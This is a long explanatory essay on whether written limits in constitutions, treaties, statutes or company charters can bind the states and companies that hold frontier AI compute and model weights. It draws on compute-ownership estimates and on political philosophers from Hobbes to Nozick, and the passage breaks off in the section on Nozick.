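# Binding the holders of frontier AI compute and model weights by constitution or treaty

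## What compute and model weights are, who holds them, and what binding a holder means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building or running such a system requires a very large amount of computing power (compute) and a trained model, which consists of numbers called model weights. A small group of companies controls most of the compute and the leading models, and governments can give those companies orders. Lawyers, arms-control specialists and AI researchers have proposed restraining both the companies and the governments through written rules in constitutions, treaties, statutes and company charters. It is unclear whether such rules can work, because nobody else may be able to punish a party that controls the compute or the weights.

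### Training a model and running it

Frontier systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and the output is nonsense. In training, the developer's software feeds the network a piece of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of development that uses the most compute. The total depends on how many weights the model has, how much data the developer uses and how many times the software goes over the same data. Developers count it in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic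 such as one multiplication. A training compute threshold is a number of these operations above which a developer must declare a training run, or may not start it.

When training stops, the weights are a file. To run the model, an operator loads the file into the memory of a set of chips, which use the weights to compute a response to whatever a user types. The operator can run many copies at once. Producing one answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but serving many users takes a lot. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI serves around one billion users, and that in 2025 it used about half its compute to run its products and the rest for research and training. A thief with a copy of the weights would therefore still need many chips to run the model at a similar scale.

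### Why compute is easier to control than weights

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute useful for regulating AI. It is detectable, since large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a guard can keep people away from a chip. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count chips and operations. Its supply is also concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

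Epoch AI's work is a fair test of the first property because Epoch AI has no power to inspect anything. Its staff find data centres from company announcements, building permits and satellite pictures, and often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible on it. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is good for an outsider. But according to the same page, sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the organisation's database, which covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Satellite pictures of cooling equipment also don't show what the chips inside are calculating, so an outsider can detect a large data centre far more easily than a forbidden use of one.

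Weights have almost none of these properties. Sastry and colleagues class trained models, along with data and algorithms, as goods that are easy to share and that one person can use without leaving less for others. An owner knows when a government has seized a data centre, but may never learn that it has copied the weights, because the original is still there. A court can order the return of a building, but returning a file does not show that the taker has kept no other copy.

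Some developers publish their weights. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that these "open" models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index since January 2026. If that gap persists, exclusive control of any one set of weights is most valuable for a few months, and a holder who wants to stay ahead has to keep training, which takes compute.

### Who holds them at the end of 2026

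The largest AI data centre by power is the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, somewhat more than San Diego's average draw. Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at about 946 megawatts and Stargate Abilene in Texas at about 824. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, which also depends on chip quality. The gap to China is wide on this measure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei owns the chips, has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of that of Colossus 2. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing capacity.

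Epoch AI calculates from chip sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The companies that build the leading models overlap only partly with these five. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the model builders at the end of 2025, the latest date for which it has published a comparison.

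| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company's |
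| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that their ranking means little. All these figures are also a year old, and OpenAI quadrupled its compute in each of the two preceding years.

The developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Customers can buy access to these models over the internet but cannot download the weights.

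Governments barely appear in these lists. Even the category of Chinese owners in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* means companies based in China, and Epoch AI notes that it does not imply state ownership. Governments control compute and weights mostly through their power over the companies, which is a reason to consider more than ownership.

### Title, custody and direction

Title, custody and direction of AI compute and model weights can belong to different parties, whereas one party usually has all three for a house or a car. Title is legal ownership. Custody is physical possession, which means having the chips in one's building or the weights on one's machines. Direction is the ability to decide what the chips compute or who may use the model. For deciding whom a limit must bind, the holder is the state or company with working control, whoever has title.

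People can legally own compute but have very little control over it. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or the builder of a data centre may own part of it jointly with the AI company, often through a company that exists only for that purpose. This is true of some sites that Epoch AI attributes to xAI (since bought by SpaceX and now trading as SpaceXAI). The investors have a claim on the asset but do not decide what the chips are used to train.

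Colossus 1, also in Tennessee, is the clearest case of custody without direction. Epoch AI's table of sites lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic, a competitor, as the user. According to SpaceX's filing for its share offering, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also claimed a "right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but Euronews (2026) could not confirm that the contract contains it. That right may matter less than it sounds, because the notice clause already lets SpaceX take the chips back for any reason, only more slowly. Anthropic is therefore the holder day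 to day, but SpaceX is the holder over a horizon of three months.

In June 2026, the US government exercised direction over two AI models without having title to their weights or custody of them. On 12 June it applied export controls to Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. For those eighteen days the government had the final say over who could use the models, although Anthropic owned the weights throughout and no official needed a copy of them.

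A model can run only on machines that have a copy of its weights. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in Microsoft products, OpenAI may have no operational control over the chips and may be unable to move them to research. A rule that bound only OpenAI would not cover those chips.

### Four kinds of limit and who is supposed to enforce them

A limit is a rule that forbids acquiring compute or weights, or forbids a holder from using them in certain ways. It can appear in four kinds of document, each with a different enforcer.

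A constitutional limit restrains the state itself, for instance by forbidding it to take private property without payment. Courts enforce the limit by declaring acts that breach it unlawful, but they depend on officials to obey or carry out the ruling. A treaty limit is a promise between states, such as a shared cap on the size of training runs. The other parties enforce it by imposing sanctions or by no longer honoring their own commitments. Some treaties add inspectors or a tribunal, but neither commands a police force inside the state that breaks the promise.

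Statutes and contracts are the usual ways to bind a holder. Regulators, prosecutors and courts enforce statutes. The June export controls rested on statute, because the executive imposed them under trade law. A party to a contract enforces it by suing or withdrawing, as SpaceX and Anthropic each can. Treaties also depend on statutes, because a treaty usually binds a company only after the company's own state has put it into national law.

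A charter limit is a limit that a company sets for itself in its founding documents or a published policy. The company's directors are supposed to enforce it, sometimes alongside shareholders or trustees, and often the same people can amend it. When Anthropic described the end of the June episode, it promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and a share of its compute for testing. In the same text it asked for strong regulation that would apply common rules to every frontier developer, so it did not regard its own promise as a substitute for law.

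### When a holder keeps a limit

Suppose that the holder has no scruples about the rule and weighs only costs and gains. It keeps the limit when

p × L ≥ G

In this compliance condition, p is the probability, from 0 to 1, that others detect a breach. L is the loss the holder suffers from punishment if they do, and G is what the holder gains by the breach compared with keeping the limit. L and G must be in the same unit, which can be money or anything else the holder cares about. Economists reason about ordinary crime in much the same way.

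Suppose a company's licence forbids training runs above a certain threshold, and a secret run above it would be worth $4 billion to the company (G). Inspectors would notice such a run half the time (p = 0.5), and the fine plus the loss of the licence would cost the company $6 billion (L). The expected loss from cheating, p × L, is $3 billion, which is less than the $4 billion gain, so the company cheats. The regulator could fix this by improving inspection enough to raise p to 0.7, which would bring the expected loss to $4.2 billion, or by leaving inspection unchanged and raising the penalty to at least $8 billion.

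More inspection cannot make up for an L smaller than G, because the condition requires p ≥ G/L and p cannot exceed 1. Detection therefore deters only where a sufficient punishment follows. This is one reason to separate detecting breaches from deterring them, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board does when it lists the uses of verification, the means by which others check on a holder.

The formula treats punishment as certain once a breach is detected; if a regulator punishes only half of the breaches it finds, the left-hand side halves. It ignores people who obey out of duty or habit, and any civil service has many of them. It is also static, whereas a holder that grows stronger may shrink L from one year to the next. The formula is a test for the worst case, in which no one complies out of goodwill. In that case, limits on compute start with an advantage over limits on weights, because p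 is close to 1 for a hidden gigawatt data centre and much lower for a secretly copied file.

A sovereign, meaning an authority with no legal superior in its own territory, is the hard case because its L is low. If a government agency makes the forbidden run from the invented example on its own machines, G is still $4 billion. But the regulator now belongs to the same government, so a fine would only move money from one public account to another. A judge could order the agency to stop, but the officers who would carry out the order work for the executive. The agency would still face angry voters, distrustful allies and perhaps companies that refuse to cooperate. If that harm comes to $1 billion, the agency gains $4 billion and loses $1 billion, even when the run is certain to be detected and p is 1.

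The June episode was similarly lopsided. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic complied the same day, which meant cutting off all its users. If Anthropic had contested the order in an American court, it would have been asking one branch of the state to restrain another.

A state can sometimes be bound from within because it is made up of many people with different interests. Judges whom the executive cannot dismiss, a legislature controlled by the opposition or a provincial government can each impose a loss on officials who break a rule, and the size of that loss, L, depends on how independent they are in practice. Foreign governments are independent by definition but have limited means to punish a breach. Most of the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, so other states would have to punish an American breach through trade, chip supplies or diplomacy, without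 control of the compute itself.

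## The case that written limits cannot bind whoever controls the resource

Sceptics about written limits hold that a rule restrains someone only if somebody else can enforce it, and that nobody can enforce a rule against the most powerful party. If they are right, a constitution or treaty records only what a ruler was willing to do anyway. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He published it two years after Parliament's side executed Charles I, at the end of a war fought largely over the limits of royal power.

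### Hobbes on promises and force

Hobbes starts with promises between ordinary people. He calls an agreement a covenant when at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he argues that justice and mercy are contrary to people's natural passions, so people need the fear of some power to make them keep their word. "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words," he writes. Without such a power, whoever performs first may get nothing in return.

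Hobbes then rules out remedies that fall short of a state. A small alliance gives no security, because a few extra men on the other side can defeat it. In a large crowd where everyone follows his own judgement, the members hinder one another and lose to a smaller group that agrees. An alliance formed for a single war breaks up once the enemy has gone. People therefore need a permanent common power, and Hobbes thinks the only way to create one is for all of them to authorise one man or one assembly, the sovereign, to act on their behalf. Kingdoms have no such power above them, so they invade one another out of fear and suspicion, as families did before there were states. A treaty between kingdoms is therefore less secure than a contract between neighbours, who share a ruler.

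In Hobbes's Leviathan, subjects make the founding covenant with one another. Each gives up the right to govern himself on condition that the others do the same, and the sovereign receives power without promising anything. Hobbes concludes in chapter 18 that the sovereign cannot break the covenant because he never made one. He adds that even if a ruler did make a promise before taking power, no judge would stand above both ruler and subject to decide whether he had broken it. They would have to settle the dispute by force, which the promise was meant to prevent.

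In chapter 24 Hobbes extends the argument to property. He argues that before there is a state, people have only what they can defend, so the sovereign creates ownership by dividing up land and goods and protecting the division. An owner may therefore exclude every other subject from his land, but not the sovereign. Chapter 26 applies similar reasoning to legislation. A sovereign can repeal a law he finds inconvenient, so his own laws do not restrain him: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Hobbes accepts that a sovereign can act wickedly and must answer to God for it, but argues that the subjects have no agreement to hold him to and no court to hear them.

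### The regress, and Austin's and Madison's versions

In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists the opinions that destroy states, including the belief that the sovereign is subject to the law. For a written rule to limit a ruler, someone has to decide whether he has broken it, and someone has to punish him if he has. If the ruler does both, the rule does not limit him. If another body does, that body is the real sovereign, and a third body would be needed to limit it, and so on. Either the chain ends in somebody whom nobody limits, or it never ends, in which case no dispute has a final answer and Hobbes expects civil war.

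In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English legal philosopher John Austin argued that law cannot, by definition, bind a sovereign. He defined a law as a command backed by a threat, and the sovereign as the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else. Anyone under a legal duty is subject to a superior's command, so a sovereign with legal duties would not be sovereign. He wrote that legally limited supreme power "is a flat contradiction in terms". He accepted that public opinion restrains rulers, but he classed constitutional restraints on a sovereign, and all of international law, as "positive morality", along with the rules of honour and fashion.

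James Madison accepted part of this argument. In *Federalist 48* (1788), one of the newspaper essays that urged Americans to ratify the new Constitution, he agreed that power is "of an encroaching nature" and argued that it is not enough to define the powers of each branch precisely and trust to "these parchment barriers". The constitutions of Virginia and Pennsylvania had drawn such boundaries, and in both states the legislature had repeatedly crossed them. His remedy, set out in *Federalist 51*, was to give the officials of each branch both the means and a personal motive to resist the others.

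Madison agrees with Hobbes that written limits alone do not restrain power, but he rejects the regress, which assumes that whoever checks a body must stand above it. Madison's branches check one another. Congress can refuse the president money, the president can veto Congress's bills, and judges can refuse to apply the acts of either. Hobbes knew of the idea and blamed the English civil war on the belief that king, Lords and Commons shared sovereignty. Branches that check one another can deadlock, with no higher body to settle the dispute. Whether that leads to war or to bargaining depends on politics and cannot be deduced from the regress.

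The sceptics' case applies to constitutions as well as treaties. In *Law for States*, Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue that constitutional law shares the defects for which people usually criticise international law. Both try to govern states, and neither has an enforcer above the state. Countries have courts, but these rely on the government's own officials for enforcement.

### Emergencies

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that Madison's circle has largely stopped working in the United States, and that emergencies show this most clearly. In a crisis the executive has the information and the staff, and can act within hours. Legislators know they are slower and less well informed, so they pass broad statutes that leave the choices to the president. Judges hear the cases months later and hesitate to overrule the people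 responsible for the country's safety.

The 2008 financial crisis is one of the main examples for those who argue that written limits cannot bind whoever controls a resource. Congress gave the Treasury authority to spend up to $700 billion on the troubled assets of financial companies, and most members expected it to buy bad mortgage debt. The Treasury bought shares in banks instead. It later lent some of the money to carmakers, after a separate rescue for them had failed in the Senate. The statute did limit the Treasury, but so loosely that the executive could change its whole plan without going back to Congress.

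Posner and Vermeule think that politics restrains presidents where law does not, because a president needs votes and needs people to believe him. A president may bind himself to show that he can be trusted, for instance by appointing members of the other party. Richard Pildes, another law professor, objected in a 2012 review that law and politics do not separate so neatly, because if the public punishes presidents for breaking the law, then the law is part of what restrains them. His objection seems partly right, but on his account the law still works only through people who care about it.

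*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, applies the sceptics' premise to AI. The author worked for some years on the technical side of a frontier AI company and wrote the essay after a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War in February 2026. The essay assumes that "when the stakes are high enough, the government can change the rules", by rewriting statutes, invoking emergency powers or taking property outright. It disclaims legal analysis and does not defend this assumption, so it is no evidence that the assumption is true. It is useful for showing what follows if one grants the assumption, which is less favourable to the government than Hobbes would expect.

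### How often states break their own constitutions

Hobbes and Madison argued from a handful of cases. "Sham Constitutions", by David Law and Mila Versteeg (*California Law Review*, 2013), was the first large attempt to count such cases. It compares the rights that each country's constitution promises with its government's behaviour, as measured by several existing datasets. Law describes the scoring in "Uganda at 50 and the problem of 'sham constitutions'" (I-CONnect, 2012). The study covers personal integrity rights (such as freedom from torture), civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. A country gets the lowest score if it promises a great deal and delivers little.

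Law and Versteeg's 2012 draft ranked Sudan last, with Zimbabwe close behind. Uganda was not among the worst twenty-five, although a Ugandan constitutional lawyer had just called its constitution "an elaborate farce". A brutal state with a short constitution can score better than a milder one with a long list of rights, because a government cannot break promises it never made. The ranking therefore measures how far governments break their constitutional promises more than how cruel they are, which suits the question of whether the text restrains anyone. Law and Versteeg also found governments that respect rights their constitutions omit. In the Spanish edition, *Constituciones aparentes* (2018), they connect compliance with a country's wealth, its location and the strength of its democracy. They add that authoritarian governments may use a constitution as a façade to win approval abroad, which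 would explain why a ruler signs limits that he does not mean to keep.

In an interview with the University of Virginia, Versteeg gave starker figures from later work with Adam Chilton. The table shows how many of the countries that guarantee a right in their constitutions fully respect it.

| Right in the constitution | Countries that fully uphold it |
|---|---|
| Freedom from torture | 12.3% |
| Fair trial | 22.9% |
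| Freedom of expression | 26.7% |

Versteeg cites 2011 data in which 40 of the world's 107 democracies tortured people frequently and another 41 did so occasionally. She says the basic patterns persist after controlling for wealth, population, judicial independence and system of government.

These percentages don't show that the written rights have no effect. A ban on torture could halve torture and still leave a country short of full compliance. Comparing countries with and without a right is also misleading, as Chilton and Versteeg explain in Summary, Judgment's *Three trends in constitutional rights protection*. Young countries tend to have long lists of rights and poor records of respecting them, while some old democracies have short lists and good records. The correlation between promising rights and respecting them can therefore be negative even if each promise helps a little.

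*The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions* is a better test because Chilton and Versteeg try to correct for differences between countries that adopt a ban and those that don't, and use torture data corrected for biases in older measures. They find no evidence that the bans reduce torture. A null result cannot exclude a small effect, but it is what Madison would have predicted for limits that exist only on paper. Adding rights to a constitution may even do harm. *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2025) argues that a long list gives a government excuses to ignore the rights it dislikes, and supports this with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, country data from 1946 to 2018 and a case study.

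Sceptics have to explain why some written limits hold better than others. Versteeg told the University of Virginia that rights exercised through organisations, such as churches, unions and political parties, are harder to violate because an organisation can lobby, sue and bring its members out to protest. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russian governments tried several times to restrict smaller religious groups, but the groups resisted and comprehensive restrictions passed only in 2016. Free speech, by contrast, declined almost at once. The ban on torture has no comparable organisation defending it, and most victims do not know each other. Large companies have lawyers, money and customers, so they might defend their rights more as churches do, although Versteeg's examples do not include companies.

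The design of a constitution also seems to affect compliance. In data on 175 countries, Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt find that compliance is highest in democracies, especially those with parliamentary or mixed systems, and lowest in military dictatorships. Governments also comply more with constitutions that allow the dismissal of a leader who violates them, as the compliance condition would predict, because a dismissal clause raises the leader's loss from a breach. But countries whose politicians already intend to obey may be more likely to adopt such a clause, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

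### Hampton: the sovereign still needs people to obey

In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), the American philosopher Jean Hampton used Hobbes's own premises against his argument. Hobbes says that people create a sovereign to stay alive. He therefore has to admit, in chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, that they keep the right to defend themselves, even against the sovereign, and that they owe obedience only while he can protect them. But then each subject has to judge whether obeying still serves his safety. Hampton concludes that Hobbes's subjects have lent their power to an agent whom they can stop supporting, rather than surrendered it.

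She also argues that a king can punish a rebel only because soldiers, jailers and clerks carry out his orders. They obey partly because they expect others to punish them if they refuse, and those others are in the same position. The sword in chapter 17 therefore consists of many people following orders. Subjects cannot hand over absolute power once and for all, because the ruler's power consists of their obedience, which they have to renew every day.

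Hobbes could answer that this shows only that subjects can overthrow a ruler, and that civil war is what he wanted to avoid. But officials can refuse an order without rebelling. In the earlier example, a government gains $4 billion from a breach and loses $1 billion. Suppose the attempt alone causes the loss. A ruler who can count on his officials goes ahead. If there is only a one in five chance that they will carry out the order, the expected gain falls to $0.8 billion and the attempt no longer pays. The officials have lowered G in the compliance condition rather than raising L, without punishing the ruler or claiming any authority over him. The regress is therefore less damaging than it looks, because people can check a ruler without a second ruler if enough of them refuse the same order, which depends on their expecting one another to refuse.

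jhallard gives what is in effect Hampton's argument for AI companies. In the essay's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to produce a version of its model without the refusals that officials dislike. The company complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their departure forces a reorganisation that slows everyone else. Investors start to price in political risk, the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the government has to rescue it. By the end the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

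The scenario is plausible because much of the knowledge in such a company is in the heads of people who are already rich and can work elsewhere. But jhallard made up the details, and a government could avoid some of the damage by moving slowly or paying well. The possibility that researchers would leave also protects a company's future models much better than its present ones. By jhallard's account, a model taken by force stays at the frontier for up to about three months, and a government with one urgent use in mind may not care what happens afterwards. The protection would also shrink if AI systems took over the researchers' work.

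### Hart: rules can make a sovereign and limit it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Austin in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines a king, Rex I, whom everyone habitually obeys, and who dies and leaves the throne to his eldest son, Rex II. Rex II signs a law on his first morning as king. Nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying him, so on Austin's theory he is not sovereign. Yet his subjects regard the law as valid at once, so they must already accept a rule that gives the last king's eldest son the right to legislate. The sovereign's authority comes from that rule, so the rule cannot simply be one of his commands.

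Hart's next step is a reply to Hobbes's point about repeal. A rule that sets who may make law can also set how they make it and on which subjects. If the rule requires a two-thirds vote, a bill that passes by a bare majority never becomes law, just as a will without the required witnesses is not a will. Such a limit removes a power rather than imposing a duty, so it needs no superior to issue threats. Hobbes is right that whoever can bind can also release, but a legislature can release itself from a given limit only if the rules let the legislature repeal it on its own.

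Both Congress and the states are legally limited in the United States, so Austin located sovereignty there in the voters. Hart replied that this makes nonsense of defining the sovereign as whoever the bulk of society habitually obeys, because the voters are most of society and would be obeying themselves. The rules for elections and amendments also determine which acts count as the voters' own, so here too the rules must come before the sovereign. Hart also argued that the lack of a central power to punish violations does not prevent rules between states from creating obligations.

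The regress therefore ends in a practice rather than in an unlimited person. Judges, ministers and police officers share a test for what counts as law, and they use it on each other. Hart acknowledged that this foundation is weak because the test exists only as long as officials use it. If they start treating a ruler's word as law despite the constitution, the limit is gone even though the document has not changed. Hungary shows how a government can escape its limits without openly breaking with the constitution. As Versteeg recounts in the University of Virginia interview, the party that won power in 2010 packed the constitutional court with sympathetic judges, stripped it of much of its power, and ignored or amended rights provisions that got in its way.

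### What is left of the sceptics' case

Hart's reply refutes Austin, because a legal limit on the highest authority is not a contradiction. Hampton's reply refutes the stronger reading of Hobbes, because no ruler has ever held power without the cooperation of other people. Madison's complaint that written words add no force of their own still stands, and the torture studies suggest that it is often true in practice.

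The surviving argument is strongest against a holder that can rewrite the limit or replace those who interpret it. It is also strong when the breach is over before anyone can refuse or protest, as in Posner and Vermeule's emergencies. It gets stronger the fewer people a breach requires. A government needs thousands of officials to collect an unlawful tax, and many of them may have doubts, but copying a file may take only one willing engineer, in which case Hampton's reply does little to answer the argument.

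## What social contract theories allow a state to take

Social contract theories derive a government's powers from an agreement that people made, or would make if they were setting up a government from scratch. Hobbes's version gives owners no protection against the sovereign, because it holds that the sovereign creates property. Most later versions put conditions on what a state may take. Officials and judges need some such standard to recognize and refuse a wrongful taking. Several of the theories also restrict anyone who acquires a resource that others need, which would include a company with a frontier model.

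### Locke: owners come before the state

John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), argues that people own things before any government exists. Each person owns himself and so owns his labour. When he gathers acorns from common woodland, he mixes his labour with them and they become his, without anyone's permission. Locke adds in section 27 that this holds at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". In section 33 he compares fencing off land to drinking from a river, which harms nobody if the whole river is left. He also forbids taking more than one can use before it spoils, though he thinks the invention of money let people agree to larger holdings.

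Locke argues in section 138 of the Second Treatise that people set up governments to make their property safer, so even the supreme power may not take any of it without the owner's consent. He reasons that a person does not own goods that someone else may rightfully take at will. He gives the example of a general, who can order a soldier to near-certain death and hang him for deserting but cannot take a penny of his money, because winning the war requires the soldier's obedience but not his savings. By the same reasoning, a government could order a company to shut down a dangerous model without acquiring any claim to the weights.

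Consent is a weaker limit on taxation than it sounds. In section 140 Locke accepts taxes if a majority agrees to them, directly or through representatives. The course notes in Justice Harvard's *This Land Is Your Land* raise the question of what would then count as a violation. Part of Locke's answer is that members of an elected assembly go home afterwards and live under the laws they have passed. This gives some protection against a reckless income tax, but very little against a tax on five AI companies, because hardly any of the legislators who vote for it will ever pay it.

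In section 222, Locke treats a legislature's seizure of property without consent as a breach of trust. The legislature forfeits its power, and the people may set up another. But Locke expects people to put up with a great deal before they do so, and says that injustice to an unfortunate individual here and there does not move them. In the compliance condition, the punishment L is enormous, but the chance that anyone imposes it over one confiscated data centre is close to zero.

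### Rousseau and Kant: the state makes property secure

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gives the community far more power over property. In *The Social Contract* (1762), each person hands over himself and everything he has to the whole community, and receives an equal part in making its laws. The community's recognition turns his possessions into property, but his right to them ranks below the community's right over everything.

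Rousseau allows the sovereign, meaning the citizens acting together, to take property only through general laws, which can define classes of people but cannot pick out individuals. In *Émile* (1762) he concludes that the sovereign may not touch the property of one person or of several, but may take everybody's, as he believed Lycurgus had done in Sparta. A statute that confiscated Anthropic's compute by name would fail this test. A statute covering every company above a training compute threshold would pass, at least formally, though if only four companies were above the threshold, it would differ little from a statute that named them.

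Immanuel Kant argues in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that one person's will alone cannot oblige everyone else to keep off a field he claims. Ownership without a state is therefore provisional, and becomes conclusive only under a common legislature that represents everybody's will. People have a duty to enter such a state, whether or not it suits them. Kant allows the ruler to tax owners, including to support the poor, but not to own private estates, because a ruler who could acquire land for himself might end up with all of it.

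Kant also argues that no corporation or order may keep land forever under its own statutes, and that the state may dissolve such a body at any time if it compensates the surviving members. He was thinking of the church and the orders of knights, so the rule does not transfer directly to a company with shareholders. Still, it allows the state to expropriate property if it pays compensation. Kant denies that subjects may rebel against a ruler who ignores such limits, so they can only complain publicly.

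### Rawls: owning a factory is not a basic liberty

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own wealth, talents or beliefs. They first agree on equal basic liberties, which a government may not trade away for economic gain. These liberties include the right to hold personal property but not the right to own the means of production.

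Rawls's *Justice as Fairness* (2001) counts a liberty as basic only if people need it to develop and use two capacities, one for a sense of justice and the other for forming and pursuing a plan of life. People need a secure home and belongings for that, because otherwise they depend on others, but they do not need to own a power station, so owning one is not a basic liberty. Rawls also rejects the socialist counterpart, an equal basic right to share in controlling publicly owned industry. Whether an industry should be public or private depends on each country's history and on his second principle, which requires fair equality of opportunity and allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

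Data centres and weights are means of production, so a Rawlsian legislature could take them if that improved the prospects of the worst off. It would also have a reason to act early, since Rawls rejects forms of capitalism that let a small class nearly monopolise productive assets. Under his principles, the state that took over could not force researchers to stay, because he treats free choice of occupation as a constitutional essential. It would also have to preserve citizens' roughly equal chance of political influence, which would be difficult if the executive controlled the only frontier model.

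### Buchanan: a contract between unequals

Rawls's parties are equal because none of them knows how strong he is. The American economist James Buchanan drops that assumption in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He starts from anarchy, where people divide their effort between producing, stealing and guarding, and the strong end up with more. Everyone could still gain by putting less effort into attack and defence, so they agree to disarm and to recognise one another's holdings.

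The agreement creates a state with two jobs. The protective state, which Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019) places at the constitutional stage, enforces the agreed rights like a referee and has no authority to change them. The productive state comes afterwards and supplies goods that people cannot easily buy alone. Fraser Institute's *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) uses roads as the example. Taxes pay for these goods, so the state may take money only as part of an exchange that leaves people better off. Ideally everyone would agree to each exchange, but unanimity takes too much bargaining, so the parties settle in advance for a less demanding voting rule.

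On this view, the protective state could stop a company from using a model to attack others, and the productive state could tax people to buy compute for public use. Neither could take a company's weights just because officials wanted to use them.

In Buchanan's theory, the parties are unequal and so have unequal bargaining power. According to Econlib, people who are better at predation than at production may have to be bought off before they agree. Buchanan concedes that the weak might even accept slavery if it spared both sides from fighting, though he is describing a bargain that could arise, not recommending it. He also expects changes in relative strength to strain the agreement, since a party that would now do better in renewed anarchy has less reason to comply. A government or company that pulled far ahead in AI would be such a party.

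*The Protective State*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, argues that a state can become dangerous while doing its legitimate work. It identifies five ways this can happen, including the centralisation of power and the accumulation of skills and equipment that make coercion easier. A government data centre built to detect cyberattacks could become such equipment.

### Agreeing in advance to starve Leviathan

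Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan's *The Power to Tax* (1980) describes citizens who write a constitution expecting any future government to raise as much revenue as the rules allow and spend only part of it on what citizens want. Elections may not prevent this, so the citizens restrict what the government can tax.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that the activities open to taxation are worth B dollars untaxed and shrink in proportion to the tax rate t. Revenue is then

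R = B × t × (1 − t)

Revenue is highest at a rate of 50%, where it equals B/4. If citizens want $100 billion of public goods and expect the government to waste half its revenue, they need it to collect $200 billion, so they should let it tax activities worth $800 billion. If they let it tax activities worth $2 trillion, it will collect $500 billion, spend $250 billion on public goods and waste the rest. Economists usually recommend a broad tax base because it permits lower rates. Brennan and Buchanan recommend a narrow one because the government in their model would keep the rate high and collect more.

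Existing data centres are especially exposed to taxation because their owners can no longer avoid a tax by choosing not to build. A government could take almost all of their value this year without shrinking this year's tax base, but investors who expect this will not build more. Brennan and Buchanan see the same problem for accumulated capital in general. A government with a long horizon would therefore itself benefit from a limit that investors believed, though sceptics have long questioned whether investors should believe a written one.

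### The only water hole in the desert

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick allows the state to protect people against force, theft and fraud and to enforce contracts, but not to take property to redistribute it. His state grows out of private protection agencies, without a founding contract, but his theory of property begins with Locke's. He doubts that mixing labour with something explains how a person comes to own it, and asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the universe.

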